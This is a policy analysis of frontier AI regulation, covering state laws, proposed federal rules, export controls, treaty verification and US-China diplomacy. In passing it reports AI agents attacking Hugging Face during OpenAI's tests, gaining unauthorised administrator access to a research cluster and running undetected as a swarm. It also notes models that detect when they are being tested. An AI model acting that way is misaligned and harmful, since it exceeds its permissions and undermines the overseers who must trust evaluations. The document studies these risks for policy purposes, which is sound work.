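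For someone who mainly fears domination by a hostile state, a demonstration is close to the worst option, because it shows such states how much they could gain from AI. It could also make war more likely if a rival took the demonstration as proof that it was about to lose. Terrorists would learn from a public demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen, while governments can already learn what they need from confidential tests on harmless substitutes. People worried about a coup at home can train a secret loyalty into a small model and see whether auditors find it. Gradual disempowerment has no single dramatic event to demonstrate, and faster development would only speed it up.

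## Work out what domestic regulation can do alone

A government that wants to act before anything alarming happens can start by regulating its own companies, since this doesn't require a treaty or a change in Chinese policy. How much this achieves depends on the kind of rule and how soon the same danger could come from abroad.

### Five kinds of rule

*Disclosure and testing rules* make domestic developers publish their safety plans, test their models for dangerous abilities and report accidents, but foreign developers don't have to reveal anything. The rules do most to prevent a seizure of power at home, because auditors may find a model's secret loyalty and employees can report what their bosses are planning. They can also reveal early signs that a domestic model is misbehaving, but that reduces the risk of losing control only if somebody acts on those signs.

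*Security rules* make developers protect their model weights from thieves. They matter most to people who fear domination by a hostile state, since a spy who copies the best model ends the lead. They also keep unreleased models away from terrorists. But a rival can still distil a model that is available to customers, and security at home doesn't affect models built abroad.

*Release conditions* stop a company from offering a model until it passes certain tests. They are the main defence against misuse, but open-weight models greatly weaken them. These models have recently been three or four months behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If the United States holds back a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a terrorist may get similar help from a Chinese model a few months later. Release conditions also don't cover what happens inside the company,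 such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

*Speed limits* slow down capability progress, mostly to prevent a loss of control. A rival that can see them working may also feel less pressure to attack before it is too late. But the rival can keep advancing, so the country loses some of its lead in exchange for the extra time.

*Bans* forbid companies to build some systems. A ban that works removes domestic developers as a source of the catastrophe, but if no other country adopts one, frontier development moves abroad. For people who fear losing control of AI, the ban then delays the danger until a foreign developer poses it, and it brings about the outcome feared by those who worry about foreign domination.

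A government can also regulate a later step in the chain. If companies that sell synthetic DNA have to screen their customers' orders, they can stop an attacker whichever country's model gave the advice. An attacker could still turn to a foreign DNA supplier, but there are fewer ways around these rules than around rules on models, because a pathogen can't be downloaded as a model can.

### The law in December 2026

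Nearly all the binding American rules written for frontier models come from three states. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers.

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a year earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what legislators gave up, including annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a model trained with $25 billion of compute, the maximum fine for a first violation is therefore $1 million instead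 of $2.5 billion.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with a new one. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the revision brought the two laws closer together, though companies still have to watch some differences. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers have to register with that office by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

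Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also gives whistleblowers stronger protection, letting them report concerns anonymously inside the company and requiring the company to update them monthly on its response.

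| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed the final version | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes, stronger than California's |

All three are disclosure and testing laws, and none requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving regulators without the power to stop a model that fails the current test. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents built their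 message board, and it didn't prevent the attack.

There is still no federal law of this kind. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed the states' efforts because it fears overregulation. The dispute is mostly about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the executive branch can't preempt state laws alone. Congress can, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the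 dangers of advanced AI.

The federal government can still restrict a model when it wants to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Because the department published no test for this release condition, other developers could learn little from the order about what they would have to do.

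Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They have promised comprehensive AI legislation, but Trump can veto it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will survive.

### Amodei's five principles

The stronger rules that Amodei called for in June 2026 took shape in his November essay, which outlines five principles for a law:

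1. *Risk assessments.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or organisations they license test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company has to admit the outside evaluators that he proposed in September.
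4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could later lengthen.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this received less attention than the speed limit. It is also the biggest change from the state laws. Under these rules, a regulator could have stopped OpenAI's tests if someone had told it about the message board. The embedded evaluators are there partly to make such reports more likely.

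The speed limit has to separate acceptable uses of AI in research from dangerous ones. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to decide where between these extremes the danger begins. An inspector only has to find out which model the researchers are using and when the company finished training it.

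But the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might introduce many small upgrades and say that none was significant. The estimated delays from waiting periods depend on the wait applying to every upgrade, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

Amodei and Lifland have a more basic disagreement about the fifth principle. In September Amodei suggested either capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers caps, and expects fights over thresholds because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Lifland would still give the government the power to block a model, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

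Thresholds would be better than a cap if the tests were good. At present, models can often detect when someone is testing them, and a regulator that can't measure safety will either block too much or approve whatever the company submits. To enforce a cap, the regulator needs only an honest account of how a company uses its chips. It seems sensible to start with a cap and rely more on thresholds as testing improves.

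Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and damages beyond what a company owns don't deter it any further.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of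 leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence broadly. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which most people would call AGI. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) finds a bigger problem in the text, which is that the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But the sponsors said in their own press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would make it a crime to develop, fund or possess models that companies are using today.

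This is a serious flaw in a criminal law, though legislators could fix it by saying how much automation is too much. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might get some Republican votes. It would need to define that term, which the present bill uses once without defining. One option is a waiting period.

Redrafting the bill wouldn't stop other countries from building superintelligence. A ban would take American companies out of the race while Chinese ones were six or seven months behind. The sponsors know this, so the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Without those measures, the bill might delay the catastrophe by about half a year. Someone who thinks China would stop once the United States did has a much better reason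 to support it.

### What safety rules cost

A common objection to every rule discussed so far is that it would make America lose to China. Scott Alexander tried to measure the loss in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which mostly asked companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. The calculation goes like this:

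1. Two non-profits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company pays higher salaries, so the same work might cost it $25 million.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing therefore adds at most about 0.1%.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests. They suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1%.
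4. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If each American training run costs 2% more, the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in cost shortens the lead by three to six days. Even if his cost estimate is ten times too low and the rules add 20%, the advantage is still more than eightfold.

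Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion. Its main objection is that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but the department slows the company by far more than 2.5% because other people have to wait for its answers. Rules also keep growing once they are introduced, as financial regulation did after the 2008 crash and aviation security did after the 2001 attacks. The essay adds that brilliant young researchers may not want to work somewhere with more compliance. A commenter who knows many such researchers replied that nearly all of them want some care in building AGI, and that many have moved to Anthropic.

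Alexander meant the tenfold adjustment to cover the main objection, delay, but money is a poor measure of delay. Suppose a company makes three models a year, and a review holds up each one for 30 days before the company's researchers can use it. The review may cost almost nothing, but if each model is essential for building the next, it could delay the company by up to 90 days a year, which is half of a six-month lead. Researchers can usually keep working with the previous model, in which case they lose much less time.

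Alexander is probably right about the laws he was discussing, since publishing a safety plan doesn't hold up research and most testing can go on alongside other work. But his estimate of 1–2% doesn't apply to the proposals of November 2026, which are meant to cause delay. A 60-day waiting period could delay superintelligence by about four months, so instead of quoting his estimate, supporters have to justify the wait by explaining what people would do with the time.

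The estimate doesn't cover rules for people who use AI, either. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates. The big developers can afford lawyers, but a small clinic might give up on AI. Alexander expects China to compete mainly by putting AI into factories, drones and public services, so rules like these could hold America back more than any test of a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate such users.

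### Export controls matter more

Alexander compares the cost of safety rules with the effect of selling China more chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. Its ratios cover only new compute, so they can be larger than the ratio of the two countries' total compute.

| Policy | American advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| *All compute, Alexander's starting point* | 10 to 1 |
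| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 to 1 |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 to 1 |
| Safety rules double the cost | 5 to 1 |
| *New compute in 2026, with no chip smuggling* | 31 to 1 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 to 1 |
| The United States also sells China advanced chips | About 2 to 1 |

To shrink a tenfold advantage to a twofold one, safety rules would have to make training five times as expensive. These were projections, and Wang's later estimate of a sevenfold advantage suggests that the actual advantage is well below the top of the range. But even a large error wouldn't change the comparison. Anyone who opposes a testing law because of China should care far more about chips. Alexander complains that some prominent people, including David Sacks, have opposed both safety rules and export controls.

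A supporter of chip sales can argue that export controls will make China work harder on its own chips. Alexander replies that China is determined to make its own anyway, and would use both if it could buy American ones. Strange Loop Canon, on the other side of the argument, also says the controls are probably good, although they help Huawei.

Enforcement costs little compared with what is at stake. Alexander puts the budget of the bureau responsible for stopping smugglers at about $50 million a year, which experts consider too little. In April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), a bill to restrict exports of advanced technology to "high-risk actors". Mowshowitz lists it among three chip bills that Amodei supports.

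Export controls lengthen the lead but don't make any American model safer, so Amodei wants rules for developers as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his plan to combine regulation at home with chip controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres, better security and a crackdown on distillation. A government that only regulates at home gets less time than it expects, and one that adopts only the other measures has a longer lead but may never use it for safety.

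### Can rules help a country compete?

Alexander goes further and argues that safety rules might help America stay ahead of China. Better security contains hostile AI and also keeps out spies. Chips that report their location would help monitor a future pause and would also expose smugglers.

Strange Loop Canon answers that companies already protect their weights because the weights are worth billions, and that theft didn't seem to drive Chinese progress. The first point is less convincing after OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in 2026. Companies also have too little reason to spend on security, because they bear only part of the loss if China steals a model. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe how they secure their weights. A rule that required them to protect the weights against theft by a determined state would do much more to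 preserve the lead over China.

Alexander also argues that American caution would strengthen the people in China who want the same. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules would barely reduce America's advantage. A Chinese official who suspects a trick would learn little from a law that takes 2% off an enormous advantage, because a country determined to win could easily accept that loss. A waiting period that set the US back four months would be more persuasive. When Beijing called the September 2026 proposals fearmongering, no American law had yet slowed anybody down, so how it would respond to one that did remains unknown.

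Finally, Alexander argues that modest rules now could prevent harsh ones later, because governments overreact after disasters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads to harsh rules adding 40% to costs, for an expected cost of 4%. If modest rules add 1% to costs but halve the chance of the accident, they save an expected 2%, so they are worth having for that reason alone. If the chance of the accident were 4%, they would save only 0.8%, which is less than they cost.

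This calculation assumes that modest rules stay modest, which Strange Loop Canon doubts. The state laws partly support that doubt. Within ten months, New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and Illinois added audits, both before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But these steps were small. The Sanders bill, which appeared two months after the disclosure, would ban superintelligence and send people to prison. Leicht warns that if nobody works out good ways to pace AI now, policymakers will reach for a flawed version later, and the bill makes that warning look reasonable.

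### Why companies can't just agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it harder than Sacks suggested for AI companies to slow down by private agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the classic example is an agreement to produce less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back better models for six months, their customers could argue that this was much the same. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

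A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't argue that competition itself was dangerous. Courts do weigh the benefits of many agreements, and a common standard for testing models would have a good chance of surviving. An agreement about how fast everyone may improve their products is closer to the engineers' ban. Nobody knows how a court would rule on it, and a company's lawyers may advise against even discussing one with a rival.

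Antitrust law still lets each company slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, and lets companies lobby together for legislation. On the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. If "shared" means a private agreement among competitors, the plan raises the antitrust problem.

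Government can help by protecting an agreement between companies from antitrust claims, as it did in 2020 when it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It can also impose the same limit on every company, so they don't need an agreement. The second option is better for a slowdown, because a voluntary agreement binds only those who join. Amodei makes this argument against self-regulation in general, since one company defecting is enough to put the public at risk.

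### A test for rules at home

A government can judge a proposed rule by comparing two lengths of time. The *gap* is the time until AI beyond the rule's reach can cause the same harm. The *preparation time* is the time needed to build a defence that will also work against that foreign AI.

- Regulation at home suffices if the harm can come only from domestic AI, or if the defence will be ready before the gap closes.
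- It only spends the lead if the defence takes longer than the gap. The country then gets part of the work done and faces the danger anyway, unless other countries have joined in.
- It achieves nothing if the foreign AI is already available, or if nobody is using the time to prepare.

Suppose an American model can find dangerous flaws in the software that banks use, and an open-weight model will be able to do the same in four months. If the banks can fix the flaws in three months, a domestic rule that lets the developer give the model only to defenders until then is enough. If they need nine, the rule protects them for less than half of that time. If a Chinese model that finds the same flaws is already free to download, holding back the American one mostly hurts the defenders, as Hugging Face found.

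Applied to the main threat models, the test gives different answers:

| Threat | What rules at home achieve now | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power at home | They can suffice | The country's leaders exempt themselves |
| Cyberattack | They suffice when defenders can patch within three or four months | Open-weight models catch up faster |
| Biological attack | Release conditions spend the lead, and DNA screening lasts longer | Vaccines and other defences become much faster to make |
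| Loss of control | Speed limits spend the lead | Alignment takes only months, and foreign developers adopt it |
| Domination by a hostile state | Security and export controls lengthen the lead, and speed limits spend it | The rival no longer needs American chips or models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Rules on how people use AI help for a time | Competition from less careful economies becomes too strong |

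Loss of control is the hardest case for domestic regulation. Even if American researchers learn how to align a superintelligence within the gap, that won't protect anyone from a Chinese system whose developers ignore their methods. Either American AI would have to be good enough to defend against that system, as Amodei hopes, or Chinese developers would have to use the same methods. A speed limit also uses up the gap, and a 60-day waiting period could take about two months out of six. Legislators who pass a speed limit should write down what they expect to have ready by the time it ends, and what companies must do if no other country has agreed to slow down by then.

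## Add other countries to the plan

A slowdown at home stops working when a foreign developer catches up, so how long it can last depends on who joins it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two countries may be enough if alignment takes a year, but if it takes ten, the plan has to cover everyone who can get enough chips.

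### When restraint pays for each country

A country has to decide whether to sign an agreement, and later whether to keep it. Belief in the danger matters most for signing.

The earlier payoff tables gave a safe win a value of 10, a loss −10, a catastrophe −90 and a mutual pause 0. Suppose one country leads and has an 80% chance of winning a race. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it expects 0.95 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 0.05 × 90 = 1.2 from racing, so it won't sign an agreement to pause. At 20% it expects −13.2, so it will sign. It changes its decision at a little over 6%. The country that is behind would sign at any level of risk, since it will probably lose the race.

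Inspections matter more once both governments have signed. A government that puts the risk at 5% gains 5 if it races while the other pauses. If being stopped would cost it 5 in sanctions and lost trust, it does better to keep its word when its partners have more than a 50% chance of stopping it in time. A government that puts the risk at only 1% gains 9 by cheating, so that chance has to be above 64%. Good inspections can therefore restrain a government that hardly believes in the danger, as long as something else persuades it to sign.

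"In time" means that detecting cheating and responding to it together take less than the *breakout time*, the time a cheater needs to get from its first violation to a dangerous system. If breakout takes twelve months, detection five and the response four, the partners have three months to spare. If automated research cuts breakout to six months, and detection and response take as long as before, the partners are three months too late.

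### A halt with inspections

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would be the first members of its Executive Council and could admit other powerful states later. The coalition would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
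|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition has to approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A thousand hidden chips would reach the upper limit in 12 days, but would need 32 years for a run a thousand times larger than that. A small hoard could therefore break the rules quickly, but it couldn't soon produce anything like a frontier model.

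That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Historically, the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a training run at the upper limit would be as good as one a thousand times larger today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore restricts research that would improve general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The MIRI team admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

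The team also admits that the agreement would give up the benefits of better AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Reaching that point might require an alignment field with years of verified successes and a globally monitored project to build the next systems.

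In November 2025 the team thought its design was technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. It warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty written today would probably need those more invasive controls and be harder to design than one written in November 2025.

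### What inspectors could detect

Governments would begin verification by counting the chips. They would find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. This is feasible because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, at first in person and later, if the technology works, with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

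Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, since each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. Remote checks don't yet solve this problem, because the owner of a chip in an unknown place can decline to install the software that reports on it.

| Violation | Main evidence | Could partners detect it today? | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a huge data centre | Satellite images, power supply, chip orders | Usually | Months before it opens |
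| Training a banned model at a declared site | Inspectors with access to the chips | Only if inspectors are there | Days or weeks |
| Hiding a few thousand chips | Sales records, informants, surprise inspections | Unreliably | Months, years or never |
| Doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Unreliably | Often only when someone uses the result |

The speeds are rough judgements, because nobody has run such a system. Size makes the biggest difference, because large clusters are hard to hide. With their cooling, 100,000 H100s draw well over 100 megawatts. A thousand draw little more than one megawatt, about as much as many ordinary factories.

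Declared sites may be harder to inspect than they seem. Inspectors first have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. The two can look alike from outside, because in modern reinforcement learning a model produces much of its own training data by running. OpenAI took nearly ten weeks to find a swarm of agents on its own computers, and foreign inspectors would know less about what was normal there.

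Governments would rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch banned research. The MIRI team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the coalition allows. These measures might expose a large secret programme, because it would need many specialists and any of them might talk. They would be less likely to expose a few researchers, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

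Secret projects are therefore a strong objection to a treaty that has to last for decades, but a weaker one if it only has to last two or three years. In the short run, a government that wants a decisive lead needs a lot of chips. The MIRI team thinks that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power.

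### Pause first, then negotiate

A treaty like this would take time to negotiate, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project propose the following order:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The result could be the project's own plan for reaching 2040 without superintelligence, or something like the MIRI draft.
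3. If talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.
4. Meanwhile it looks for ways to slow China down.

Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. Amodei barely mentions international coordination in his November essay, and Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

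Pausing first means the US gives up some of its lead, so a suspicious Chinese official has more reason to believe a pause than a speech. It also limits the time for talks. If the US pauses with a six-month lead and China continues at full speed, three months of talks use up half the lead. If half of China's progress depends on copying American work, the same talks use up only six weeks of it. But the US and Russia had decades of practice negotiating nuclear treaties, and New START still took them about a year. Talks that long would use up the whole lead even in the second case.

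China could exploit this by negotiating slowly while its companies catch up. To limit that risk, the United States could ask early on for something small and checkable, such as a Chinese pause on the largest training runs within six weeks, and resume development if it doesn't happen. It would also help to write down beforehand what counts as failure, because negotiators tend to believe a deal is close, while officials who never wanted one may declare that the talks have failed after the first bad meeting.

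Even if talks fail, the third step is better than returning to full speed, because the United States would still be using its lead to work on safety, as the earlier calculations suggested it could.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

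Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers its rivals if it makes a bid for AI dominance, whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals therefore have a reason to threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. If every state knows this, the threat deters them all from making a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers already deter each other in this way, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

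This has an advantage over a treaty because neither side has to trust the other or sign anything. A government that doesn't believe AI could escape human control can still take part because it fears domination.

Critics doubt that sabotage would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a strike on data centres could escalate to nuclear war. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls it "hotly contested" whether a country could disable its rival's AI without setting off a full-scale war.

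The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but no one can say when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. Recursive self-improvement may happen inside existing data centres, so the rival may see nothing new to attack. Nuclear retaliation destroys a country, while sabotage only delays an AI project, because its owners can restore the model from a copy. If each act of sabotage delayed the project by six months and carried a 2% risk of a major war, ten years of delay would take 20 acts, with a combined risk of about 33%. The risk is much lower if the threat alone works, but a threat that nobody carries out may stop being believable.

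Deterrence also conflicts with good security. Companies that protect their models from spies make the models harder to sabotage, and a state that can't sabotage a project may turn to missiles. Governments would have to let rivals observe their data centres without letting them steal the models, and treaty inspectors have to solve the same problem.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib reject both racing and disarmament. Countries that cut their missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Frontier AI is itself useful to both, so countries that gave it up would lose its benefits along with the weapon. But software can be copied for almost nothing, so a leader that shares its best model removes its rival's reason to fear the race.

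A promise to share isn't credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib's answer is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other:

- It merges two of the most successful American and Chinese companies. Their example combines OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek".
- Both governments direct their AI investment to it, and it hires the best researchers from both countries.
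- It trains one base model and adapts it into an American version and a Chinese one.
- The two countries split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since the same model is worth little to a country that can run far fewer copies.

The last condition would be very hard for Washington to accept. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, splitting all of their compute equally would require the United States to hand over about 43% of its own. It would also have to end its export controls.

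The plan is most convincing for someone who fears war or domination, because neither country could gain a decisive advantage through the shared model. It is less convincing for someone who fears losing control of AI. Goldstein and Salib say a joint laboratory could take more care than two competing ones. But the laboratory reassures its members only while it has the best AI in the world, so it has to stay ahead of any secret project, including one in which its own researchers use what they learned there. Unless inspectors also monitor chips outside the laboratory, the race may continue, with the joint laboratory competing against secret projects.

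They also dismiss disarmament too quickly. Under the MIRI draft, hospitals would keep the AI they have but lose future improvements. That is a serious loss, but a smaller one than giving up AI.

### Resilience at any speed

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for a world with advanced AI, whoever develops it first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, even if those forces improve quickly.

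They draw on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. For example, once a country knew that its submarines would survive a surprise attack, it had less need to fire first in a crisis. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's AI breakthrough would have less reason to race or to bomb the rival's data centres.

A country can pursue Rideout without a partner, so it can start now, and the work would still be useful if a treaty failed. Rideout conflicts with MAIM, because rivals can't easily sabotage a resilient AI industry. Rideout's main weakness is that some threats may be impossible to ride out. The MIRI team expects at least one new technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, and names biological weapons as a candidate. Resilience also offers little protection against a superintelligence that no one controls, though stronger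 networks could contain weaker systems like OpenAI's swarm.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss these dangers, but they have put very little in writing. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Within a week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the system in Washington.

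*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts both governments published, which match closely. In both, the governments establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and promise a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI, although the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

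The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this "very important". But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

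| Subject | In both governments' texts | What officials or reporters said |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release |
| Incidents | A communication channel | Bessent wanted prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| Military AI | Nothing on who makes decisions | Bessent said that humans must always be involved |
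| Guardrails | Nothing | BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement without details |
| Slower development | Nothing | Trump opposed global regulation of AI |

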